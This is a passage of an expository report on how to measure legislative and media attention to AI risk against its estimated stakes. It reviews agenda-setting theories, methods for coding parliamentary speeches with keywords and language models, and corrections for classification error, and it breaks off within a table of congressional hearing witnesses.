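# Measuring legislative and media attention to AI risk against its estimated stakes

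## Why some risks get attention and others do not

Agenda setting is the process by which governments, legislatures and newsrooms take up some problems and leave others alone. Political scientists and sociologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly through domestic issues such as crime, poverty and pollution, and many have concluded that a problem's severity is a poor predictor of whether anyone in power will deal with it. In the recent case of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned of harms ranging from fraud to human extinction, and legislatures and news outlets have had to decide, often without much deliberation, how much attention to give each.

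Attention is the share of a limited resource, such as speaking time, hearing slots or news space, that an institution gives to an issue in a set period. An agenda is the list of issues the institution is seriously dealing with at a given time. This follows the political scientist John Kingdon, quoted in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, who defined an agenda as the problems to which officials and people close to them "are paying some serious attention". A venue is an institution or committee with the authority to deal with an issue, such as a parliament, a court or a regulator. An issue can get a little attention for years, in occasional speeches and opinion columns, without entering any venue's agenda.

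### Why attention is scarce

A parliament sits for a limited number of hours, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a front page has room for a few stories. Human attention is limited too, and Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from Herbert Simon's observation, in his work on organisational decision-making, that a person attends consciously to one thing at a time. Governments partly get round this by dividing the work among policy subsystems, which are small communities of officials, legislators and interest groups that together move thousands of issues forward at once. But a president or a full legislature takes up prominent issues one or a few at a time, and major policy changes tend to happen at that level. An issue can therefore have a competent community of specialists and still be absent from the agenda on which large decisions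 depend.

Policymakers usually have information about the risks they neglect. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes American policymakers as having far more information than they can sort, some of it solid and some of it propaganda. They ignore parts of it and give other parts too much weight, so a correct, published warning can reach the right official and still have no effect.

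The supply of expertise adds to the difficulty. Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* examines expert witnesses at US congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Academics made up a larger share of the witnesses when an issue was new to Congress, while think tanks and government agencies made up a larger share once it was established. Dye argues that think tanks and agencies avoid problems that may never become political because they depend on being useful to politicians, while academics answer to their peers, who reward originality. The witness counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, a new risk tends to reach a legislature with support from academics but from few of the organisations that know how to turn a concern into legislation.

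### Two senses of AI risk

In the broad sense, AI risk is any harm attributed to AI, from fraud and job loss to human extinction. Catastrophic AI risk covers only mass death, loss of human control over AI, and extinction. A newspaper could run a story about AI scams every day and never mention loss of control, so a count of articles on "AI risk" may be a very poor measure of attention to catastrophic risk.

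Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, instead sorted opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers into those about short-term risks, meaning concrete present problems, and those about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. That distinction conflates how soon a harm would occur with how large it would be. A pandemic engineered with AI's help next year would be both near and catastrophic, while a slow erosion of wages over thirty years would be distant but not catastrophic in the sense used here.

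People also disagree about which harms count as AI risks. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats those who warn of extinction as one camp among several, each with a vision of the future that can influence institutional agendas and funding. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and several co-authors replied that the focus should instead be on concrete present harms, an objection that makes sense only if there is not enough attention for both.

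### Four accounts of how attention moves

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), much of which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints. Downs described five stages:

1. Before the public sees a problem, a bad condition exists and some experts may already be alarmed.
2. A dramatic series of events, or some other cause, brings alarmed discovery, along with euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
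3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, others are bored, and by then a newer issue is usually having its own moment of discovery.
5. The issue enters a long twilight with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes founded at the peak mostly survive, so the average level of attention stays above where it began.

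Downs thought that only problems with three features could go through this cycle: most people suffer much less from them than some minority does, their causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Excitement matters because, as Downs remarked (quoted in Simonpoli, 2023), much of the public consumes news as entertainment. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, objected with some justification that Downs wavered between applying the cycle to "most" domestic problems and to only some, and never made clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. Later researchers, cited in *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, revised the cycle further to allow for broad topics, such as climate change, that can stay on the public agenda indefinitely.

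Everyday AI harms such as fraud fit Downs's description fairly well. Catastrophic AI risk fits it less neatly, since no minority is suffering from it now and, if it came, it might harm the majority too. The effect on public attention is much the same, though, because nothing in daily life reminds people of the risk. On Downs's account, we would expect interest to surge after a striking event, decline as those who sell and use AI realize what restraint would require them to give up, and then level off somewhat above where it started. Downs also held that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, which applies poorly to AI. Because the technology keeps growing more capable, the danger could rise while interest falls, so a decline in coverage would not show that the risk had declined.

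*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) focuses more on how attention surges than on how it fades. It sets out a theory called punctuated equilibrium, in which large, abrupt changes in attention or policy interrupt long periods of small adjustments. During the calm periods, a single interest may dominate a policy area and hold a "policy monopoly". The monopoly rests on an institution responsible for the issue and on a "policy image", a simple and attractive idea of what the policy is about. It counteracts pressure for change until the image changes or until opponents who failed in one venue get a hearing in another. Newcomers then feel entitled to intervene, which attracts press coverage, and the coverage attracts more newcomers. Civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise, but began to lose it once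 opponents linked it to danger.

Baumgartner and colleagues explain that either one great shock or an accumulation of minor events can trigger a large response, so the size of the trigger does not predict the size of the response. A focusing event is a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, follows earlier work in holding that an event becomes focal to the extent that media and political discussion carry it to a wider public. Using focusing events to explain media coverage is therefore partly circular, because coverage helps make an event focal.

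On this account, attention to AI risk would depend largely on the prevailing image of AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of policy reports from US states, found that they presented AI as inevitable and revolutionary, and its dangers as fixable by regulation. Industry had disproportionate weight in the committees, and the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. This image resembles the one that once protected nuclear power. While it lasts, Baumgartner and Jones would expect catastrophic risk to get little attention, and would not expect that attention to grow in step with the evidence. They would expect it to jump if the prevailing image became one of danger, or if the issue moved, for example, from a commerce committee to one concerned with national security. State reports are only one kind of record, and the image of AI may be quite different in other venues.

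Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) addresses a different question, why attention so often leads to nothing. It describes three streams that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should act on. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and argue over cost and feasibility. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power. When the three meet, a policy window opens for a while, and advocates with a proposal ready can use it.

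A warning about AI adds only to the problem stream. The 2023 open letter supplied both a problem and a proposal, but on Kingdon's account these are not enough unless some government also sees a reason to act. Some peaks of attention will therefore probably produce no law, and a law may follow a fairly minor event because a draft was ready and an election had just changed the majority. Kingdon's account is hard to use for measurement because it depends so much on timing. It helps predict when attention will matter, but is little help in predicting how attention will rise and fall.

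In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argue that social problems compete for attention. They define a social problem as a condition that people have succeeded in labelling as one, and, as *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* summarises their view, the magnitude of the condition has no bearing on whether the labelling succeeds. The labelling happens in public arenas, including legislatures, courts, news media, films, foundations and the research community. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as a newspaper's column space or the number of hearings a committee can hold. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* lists what helps a claim win a place: drama, novelty without tedious repetition, the backing of political and economic interests, a fit with the arena's routines, and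 a link to wider cultural preoccupations. Success in one arena tends to spread to others. In the version of the model quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins.

Attention is still scarce on the internet. Maratea found that blogs made room for more claims but that readers and journalists concentrated on a few well-known ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that where engagement decides what people see, sudden and emotional events crowd out slower risks even when the slower ones matter more, and prevention never builds the political support it would need to compete. The paper models this loop with differential equations, which do not establish how strong it is in an actual parliament.

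On this view, bias, job loss, disinformation and extinction compete with each other for the attention given to AI, and AI as a whole competes with war, prices and health care. Extinction is dramatic, but repeated warnings about it stop being news. Economic interests can favour attention to AI risk as well as oppose it, since industry chief executives were among those who signed the 2023 letter. Attention in one arena also need not match attention in another. Of the 74 Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues analysed, academics alone wrote 31 and politicians 14, while the Swedish parliament had been relatively silent on AI, so the opinion pages were a poor proxy for attention in parliament.

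### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts overlap, and Baumgartner and Jones built theirs partly on Downs. They disagree most about whether the facts of a problem affect how much attention it gets. Hilgartner and Bosk give the problem's size no role. Downs gives it a small one, holding that the public's sense of crisis reflects the attention cycle more than any change in real conditions. Jones and Baumgartner are more hopeful because they find that democratic governments do respond to information, though in bursts and seldom in proportion to it. For AI risk, the disagreement bears on whether neglect could last indefinitely or would end in a late, rushed response.

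The accounts also differ on what follows a peak in attention. In Downs's account, attention declines as a matter of course. In Hilgartner and Bosk's, decline depends on competing problems and on whether a problem's promoters can keep it fresh. In Baumgartner and Jones's, the loss of attention may matter less than the new institutions that remain. A single spike in news coverage fits all of these accounts. Telling them apart requires long series from more than one institution, covering the years before the spike, the level to which attention returns, and whether other venues followed.

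### Attention and the stakes

Attention is easily confused with concern, support and action, which sometimes accompany it. Concern is how worried people are, support is their approval of a particular measure, and action is what a government does, such as passing a law or funding an agency. Jones and Baumgartner open their book with a speech from July 2003, in which Senator James Inhofe spent two hours arguing in the US Senate that catastrophic global warming was a hoax. The speech gave climate change two hours of attention but expressed no concern about it and no support for measures to address it. In other cases, attention, concern and action rise together. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem all climbed at once. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending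 on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues note that coverage, hearings and public concern stopped moving together after 1968. Even for the years when all three rose, they could not say which had driven the others.

Judging whether AI risk gets attention in proportion to its stakes requires a count of attention in a defined record, an estimate of the stakes that others can inspect, and a set of other risks for comparison. The stakes are the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in deaths, money or another stated unit. The comparison is needed because one per cent of a parliament's hearings can't be called high or low without knowing the share that pandemics or road accidents get. Even then, a legislature might reasonably spend more time on a modest risk that a single law would end than on a grave one it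 cannot affect. A gap between attention and stakes is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, which may justify the gap.

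## Deciding what counts as a mention of AI risk

Measuring attention to AI risk requires deciding what counts as one item, which risks qualify, and how to find the qualifying items. These choices can change the result more than a real change in attention would. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, searched 9,821 annual reports of British listed companies for statements about AI. Of the 2025 reports, 65.5 per cent mentioned AI and 41.2 per cent mentioned it as a risk. The second share falls to about 30 per cent if the passage must link the risk to AI explicitly, and to 4.3 per cent if it must describe a specific mechanism together with concrete controls or targets.

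### The unit

An item can be a word, a sentence, a speech, an article or a whole hearing. Attention is a share of a limited resource, so the best unit is the one that tracks how much of that resource went to the issue. In a parliament, that is probably the word, because the number of words is roughly proportional to speaking time. But a single word rarely reveals the subject, so a coder has to read at least the sentence around it. Whole speeches give enough context, but a speech with a passing remark about AI risk counts as much as a half-hour speech on the subject. The problem is worse with hearings, since a three-hour hearing on bank regulation with one question about AI counts either in full or not at all.

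*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a blog post from the Reimagine ADM research project, searched British parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 1,025, over 250 of them from 2018. Parliament debated a committee report on AI that year, but many politicians only included AI in lists of fashionable technologies. Keeping only the sentences that mentioned AI removed the unrelated material, but the remaining text was so hard to interpret that the author kept going back to the full speeches. A reasonable compromise is to classify each passage in its context and then record how many of its words concern the risk. Jaworski and Sutton used the two paragraphs on either side of each keyword as context.

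Researchers need to choose what goes into the denominator as carefully as they choose what counts as a mention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments, leaves out procedural remarks and everything said by the chair. Including them would make a parliament whose chair speaks often appear to pay less attention to every issue.

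### Which risks, and whether dismissals count

A coder can count all talk of AI, only talk of AI risk broadly defined, or only talk of catastrophic AI risk. Recording all three is safest, because a rise in the narrowest count may just reflect a rise in talk about AI generally. Existing categories often don't match these definitions. For example, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a single category for system safety and failures that covers both chatbots with weak guardrails and the end of humankind.

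A speech that dismisses the risk still takes up speaking time, so it counts as attention, just as Senator Inhofe's two hours on global warming did. The speaker's attitude belongs in a separate column. *Why They Disagree* (2025) recorded attitudes in this way for 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 speaker appearances. Two language models assigned each conclusion to one to three topics and labelled it pessimistic, neutral or optimistic on each. One speaker held that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems being too capable. The models labelled this optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability, so it would count as attention to existential risk but not as a warning about it. Without that column, a rise in sceptical speeches would look like growing alarm. Coders also need a rule for remarks too slight to count, such as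 a one-line joke about killer robots.

### Three ways to classify text

The simplest method is a keyword list. The researcher writes down terms for AI and terms for danger, and a program flags every text that contains at least one of each. The list in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) has 33 AI terms and 22 families of risk words. These families expand to 139 forms, so "danger" also covers "dangerous" and "endanger". The search costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can repeat it.

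A keyword list can count passages that aren't about AI risk and miss ones that are. If a legislator calls a budget cut an existential threat to the local hospital and later in the same speech praises AI for reading X-rays, the speech matches both the AI terms and the risk terms on a typical list. Jaworski and Sutton checked 474 passages that had passed their keyword filter and found that 165 were not about AI. A list also goes out of date. The one in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* includes "artificial general intelligence" but not "superintelligence", so it would miss a speech that used only the newer word. A search for "AI" finds "frontier AI" but not "frontier models". When politicians change their vocabulary, the count can fall while attention stays the same. Allaham and colleagues relied less on guesswork by taking 40 keywords from frequent phrases in news articles and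 incident reports, although these keywords also reflect the period in which the articles appeared.

A second method is to train a classifier. People label a set of examples by hand, and a statistical model learns from them how to label the rest. Most of the work is in the hand-labelling. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, assembled three political datasets with between about 4,700 and 21,000 training examples each. Labelling enough examples is much harder when the topic is rare. If one speech in a thousand concerns catastrophic AI risk, a random sample of 10,000 speeches will contain about ten examples. Coders then have to search for more with keywords, and the classifier learns to recognise only the kinds of speech that the keywords found. Trained classifiers also do poorly with implicit references. Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised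 classifiers*, found that a language model correctly labelled political Twitter messages of this kind where trained classifiers failed.

The third method uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, together with a codebook. A codebook is a document that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. The researcher puts it into the model's instructions along with the text, and the model returns a label. Halterman and Keith recommend a fixed format for each entry. An entry for catastrophic AI risk might read:

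- **Label:** CATASTROPHIC
- **Definition:** The speaker discusses whether AI could cause mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction.
- **Include:** Denials that this could happen; weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help.
- **Exclude:** Job loss, fraud and bias, however severe; "existential threat" said of anything smaller than humanity.
- **Positive example:** "Ministers assure us that these systems will always obey. I doubt it."
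- **Negative example:** "AI is an existential threat to our local newspapers."

Labelling text with a language model has become cheap. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables costs about $337 with a mid-priced model if each request covers one tweet and one variable, and under $50 if it covers 25 tweets and all four variables. They tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded. Six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per request. Parliamentary speeches are much longer than tweets, so both the price and the safe batch size will differ. Writing a good codebook still takes knowledge of the subject and several rounds of revision.

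A language model may apply the everyday meaning of a label instead of the codebook's. Halterman and Keith note that one well-known dataset counts rallies in support of a politician as protests while another excludes them, so a model that applies the everyday meaning of "protest" to both will mislabel these rallies in at least one. The small models they tested in 2024 often failed to follow the codebook, and further training on hand-coded examples improved results by up to 55 per cent. Current models are much better, but they still tend to apply labels too freely. Among the passages Jaworski and Sutton checked by hand, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 40 as reporting actual harm from AI, and all 40 labels were wrong.

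Chueri and Törnberg combined two of the methods. They first searched 1,514,950 speeches using deliberately broad keyword lists in many languages, which left 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model to keep the 5,317 that connected AI with work. In this order, the keyword lists need to be broad because the model can remove false hits but can't recover speeches that the keywords missed.

### Checking the codebook and the classifier

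Validation starts with two people who code the same texts independently, using only the written codebook. The percentage of texts on which they agree is a poor guide when the topic is rare. Suppose that each coder flags 10 of 1,000 speeches and that they have only 5 of these in common. They agree on 99 per cent of the speeches, almost all of them irrelevant, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Krippendorff's α, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

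α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the coders disagree on 1 per cent of speeches and would disagree on about 2 per cent by chance, so α is about 0.5. Cohen's κ, another common statistic for two coders, gives nearly the same value here. The problem also occurs in practice. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded texts from 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14 per cent of labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85 per cent but α was below 0.45.

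Low agreement between coders is usually a reason to improve the codebook before looking for better coders. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. High agreement can also mislead if the coders settled difficult cases in conversation without writing down their decisions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a codebook on how governments claim credit for European Union decisions. Its original coders reached an α of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outsiders who, like a language model, had only the published codebook to work from reached about 0.43.

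Once the coders agree well enough, they settle their remaining differences and use the resulting labels to judge the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the classifier flags. Researchers often report F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), but a low F1 does not identify the cause of the errors. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten of the disputed texts for each type of error. The classifier may have broken a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, the codebook may be vague, or the definition may leave a question open, such as whether a speech about autonomous weapons concerns loss of control.

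The final test must use held-out texts, meaning texts that nobody consulted while writing the codebook. In one of Tai and Li's cases, the rule for assassinations covered any body found with bullet wounds, even when nothing suggested the killer had targeted the victim. They tightened this rule and the one for the leftover category "other", and the F1 score for "other" on 1,045 held-out reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

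For a rare topic, a random held-out sample will contain very few positive cases, so researchers usually code a large share of the flagged texts and a smaller random share of the unflagged ones, then weight each group back to its true size. Skipping the unflagged texts makes recall look too high. For example, Jaworski and Sutton's recall of 0.97 for AI risk applies only to passages that passed the keyword filter, and they acknowledge that the filter misses companies that write vaguely about "intelligent systems".

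### How language models perform on political text

Nakamura and colleagues made the most direct comparison between language models and human coders. For each of their 14 studies, 13 models and the three doctoral students who wrote the paper applied the same codebook to the same 100 texts. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average agreement (α) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the students. Recent models agreed with the students better than 165 paid online workers did, though the workers coded smaller sets of the texts. The students deliberately coded without training or discussion, so a trained team would probably set a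 higher standard.

The results of Chueri and Törnberg are closer to what a study of AI risk in parliaments would need. Their model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified speeches about AI and work with 96.9 per cent precision, 95.7 per cent recall and a κ of 0.947, measured against one person's coding of 538 speeches. κ fell to 0.679 on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and coded by a second person. Loss of control is a less familiar subject than work, so catastrophic risk would probably produce a larger share of difficult cases.

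Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, replicated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's. Even the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. The error rate was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where it approached 70 per cent. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect.

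This is compatible with the findings of Nakamura and colleagues, who compared labels, not the conclusions drawn from them. A model can match human coders on most texts and still err more often on one party's or one year's speeches, which is enough to create a difference where none exists. Newer models than those in the 2025 study may make fewer such errors, but researchers can still choose among models and instructions. They should therefore fix both before seeing the results and report the results under a few reasonable alternatives. Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels used alone gave fewer false positives than large sets of uncorrected model labels, but this helps little with a topic so rare that 100 random speeches may not include a single example.

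Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under a good codebook. The lower end excludes all the ambiguous texts and the upper end includes them all. If 10 speeches clearly concern catastrophic risk and another 15 might, the range of 10 to 25 is more informative than a single number in between.

### Correcting a share for known errors

The table below, called a confusion matrix, uses invented figures to show how a classifier might perform on 1,000 hand-coded speeches, 20 of which concern catastrophic AI risk.

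| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns catastrophic AI risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is 18/20, or 0.90. Specificity, the share of irrelevant speeches that the classifier leaves unflagged, is 931/980, or 0.95. The classifier is right about 949 of the 1,000 speeches, but it flags 6.7 per cent of them when the true share is 2 per cent. Its precision is only 27 per cent because the 49 irrelevant speeches it flags outnumber the 20 relevant ones. If only one speech in a thousand were relevant, even a specificity of 0.99 would produce about ten false hits for each real one. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes this problem for a similarly rare subject, pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports.

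If the error rates are known, it is possible to work back from the observed share to the true one. The observed share is made up of true hits and false hits:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true share, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

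corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the table, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true share. The formula is useful for speeches that nobody has hand-coded. If the same classifier flags 3,000 of another 50,000 speeches, or 6 per cent, the corrected share is about 1.2 per cent, or roughly 590 speeches.

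That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The specificity was measured on 980 irrelevant speeches, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.936 and 0.964. A specificity of 0.964 gives a corrected share of 2.8 per cent, while 0.936 gives a share below zero, because the observed share is then smaller than the false-positive rate. Sensitivity is also uncertain, since it was measured on only 20 speeches. A published figure should include all of this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to compare reviews of scientific papers, and accounted for the uncertainty by redrawing the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

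Preventing false positives is usually better than correcting for them. Chueri and Törnberg's keyword search raised the share of relevant speeches from 0.35 per cent of the whole collection to 27 per cent of the remaining candidates. In this smaller pool, a modest error rate no longer produces far more false positives than true cases.

The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the share, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns about mismatches between the two. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag almost one in ten speeches that are a hundred sentences long.

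### Errors that change over time

Classification errors distort a comparison between two periods only to a limited extent if their rates stay constant. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that subtracting one observed share from another cancels out the false positives and leaves the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the error rates change between periods, they can create a false trend or hide a real one. The hypothetical cases below start from the classifier in the table above.

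| | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| Attention doubles, errors stay the same | 4% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.4% |
| Attention stays the same, false positives increase | 2% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 8.7% |
| Attention doubles, half the hits vanish behind new words | 4% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 6.6% |

If error rates stay constant, the rise of 2 points is measured as 1.7 points. That is tolerable, although it makes a doubling look like an increase of only a quarter. If "existential threat" becomes a fashionable phrase for ordinary problems, false positives may increase enough to produce a larger apparent rise with no change in attention. If speakers switch to "superintelligence" and the keywords aren't updated, a real doubling can go undetected.

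Changes in the source have similar effects. Reimagine ADM used a collection of debates that ended in July 2022 and extended it to April 2024 by adding debates with AI in the title. The earlier part includes mentions of AI in debates on other subjects, but the later part does not, so their counts are not directly comparable.

Changes in a method's error rates over time matter more when the measured trend is small. Jaworski and Sutton tested their classifier only on reports published in 2023 and 2024 by large companies, so its error rates for 2020 are unknown. Even so, a modest change in those rates could not explain a rise from 2.8 to 41.2 per cent in the share of reports that mention AI risk. Chueri and Törnberg's keyword searches flagged 1.06 per cent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in early 2026. An increase of less than one percentage point in the false-positive rate would be enough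 to explain that rise.

The main protection is to hand-code a sample from every period and estimate each period's error rates separately, because applying one year's correction to another assumes that the error rates have not changed. New keywords should apply to the whole series, not just to the years after they became popular. The same language model should also code the whole series. Chueri and Törnberg ran all their coding with one model version on two days in July 2026, so a change of model cannot account for any trend they found. A project that adds speeches every month will eventually have to replace its model. It should then run the old and new versions on the same hand-coded speeches and recode the earlier years.

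## Counting attention in legislatures

Some records of a legislature's work take a member much less effort to get into than others. An aide can put out a press release about AI within the hour, while a hearing on AI takes up one of a committee's limited slots. The most informative records are those with limited space, where covering one subject leaves less room for others. Counts from each record also need their own denominator, because the number of sitting days, speeches and bills changes from year to year.

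| Record | What it captures | Cost to a legislator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor debates | What members say in the chamber, including passing remarks | Low for a remark, high for a whole debate | All words or speeches, or sitting days if the count is by day |
| Committee hearings | What a committee chose to examine and whom it heard | High for the chair, low for a member asking a question | All hearings, or all words spoken in them |
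| Questions to ministers | What individual members want the government to answer | Very low if written, higher if oral | All questions of the same kind |
| Bills | Proposals that members want to pass or be associated with | Low to introduce, high to advance | All bills introduced in the period |
| Laws | Proposals that won a majority | Very high | All laws enacted in the period |
| Press releases | What members want voters and reporters to hear | Almost nothing | All releases by the same members |

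### Mentions in debates

The broadest count of debates comes from the AI Index, an annual publication of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the published proceedings of about 80 legislatures. It found 2,175 in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) revised the 2023 figure to 1,557 and reported 1,889 mentions for 2024. Mentions therefore rose by 21 per cent in 2024 on the later report's figures, but comparing its 2024 figure with the earlier report's 2023 figure would wrongly show a fall of 13 per cent.

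The figure for 2023 fell by 28 per cent in the 2025 report, although a footnote calls the differences from earlier totals minor. The footnote and the methods appendix explain that the team had begun to count each legislative session only once, however often speakers used the phrase in it. The appendix to the 2024 report gives no such rule. The list of legislatures also lost Angola, Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Gambia, Israel and Samoa, but this probably explains much less of the drop.

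The change affected some countries far more than others. In the 2024 report, the United Kingdom had 1,490 mentions for 2016 to 2023, the most of any country. In the 2025 report it had 710, even though the period was a year longer. Spain had 886 mentions up to 2023 in the 2024 report. The 2025 report gives it 1,200 up to 2024, including 314 in 2024, which leaves the same 886 for the earlier years, so the team had probably been counting Spain by session all along. Spain therefore overtook the United Kingdom because of a counting rule, and a reader who had only the 2025 report might easily conclude that Spain's parliament pays more attention to AI than any other.

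Both rules have odd effects on the comparison between countries. Spain's 314 sessions in 2024 outnumber the weekdays that year, so the search must have covered committees, or more than one sitting a day. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and doesn't publish full proceedings, so the team searched only the premier's annual report on the government's work. Under the session rule, China can't score more than one mention a year. For the 2024 report, the team could search some databases only by title and had to fall back on the websites' own search functions.

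Counting sessions creates a ceiling too. Once AI comes up at every session, the count can't rise, even if members go from one remark per session to hours of debate. A day-long debate on human extinction would add one to the total, as would a minister's passing reference to AI in hospital scheduling. Below the ceiling, analysts still need to divide the count by the number of sessions. Suppose AI comes up at 90 of a parliament's 150 sessions in one year and at 70 of 100 in the next, when an election shortens the calendar. The count falls by 20, while the share rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The AI Index reports don't give these shares.

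Chueri and Törnberg's study of 33 parliaments shows that it is feasible to measure attention as a share of all speeches, since they collected every speech and not only those that matched their keywords. However, they studied work, so their results provide little evidence about attention to catastrophic risk. A single scheduled debate can also dominate a year's count, as the 2018 debate on a committee report illustrates in Reimagine ADM's study of Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. An analyst should therefore check the timetable before attributing a peak to a change in members' concerns.

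Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) no longer counts mentions of AI in the world's legislatures, and its methods appendix has no entry for such a count. It also dropped the counts of bills proposed in the US Congress and of mentions in congressional committee reports. The global series therefore ends in 2024, and it never distinguished AI risk from AI in general.

### Committee hearings and witnesses

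In place of those series, the 2026 report has a new one on hearings in the US Congress. At a hearing, a committee questions invited witnesses, usually for a few hours. As Stanford HAI explain in the appendix, the team searched the titles and descriptions of hearings for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm", then checked by hand that AI was the central focus. They found 107 hearings since January 2017, with 425 appearances by witnesses. (The appendix puts the end of the data at 30 January 2025, probably a misprint for 2026, since there are 102 witnesses from 2025.)

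The number of witnesses was 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The report correctly describes this as twentyfold growth since 2017, but the multiple is not very informative because the starting number is so small. Hearings in the data had four witnesses on average, so the five in 2017 probably came from one or two hearings. Most of the growth came between 2022 and 2023, when the number rose more than sevenfold. In 2025 it was 22 per cent lower than in 2023. Both years began a two-year Congress, so members being away campaigning can't explain the fall.

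Whether AI also lost attention relative to other subjects depends on the total number of hearings Congress held, which is not in the report. If committees held a quarter fewer hearings in 2025 than in 2023, AI would have kept its share. A hearing with six witnesses also does not take twice as long as one with three, so counting hearings, or better still words spoken, would measure attention better than counting witnesses.

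The witnesses came from increasingly different places, as the report's breakdown by Congress shows:

| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
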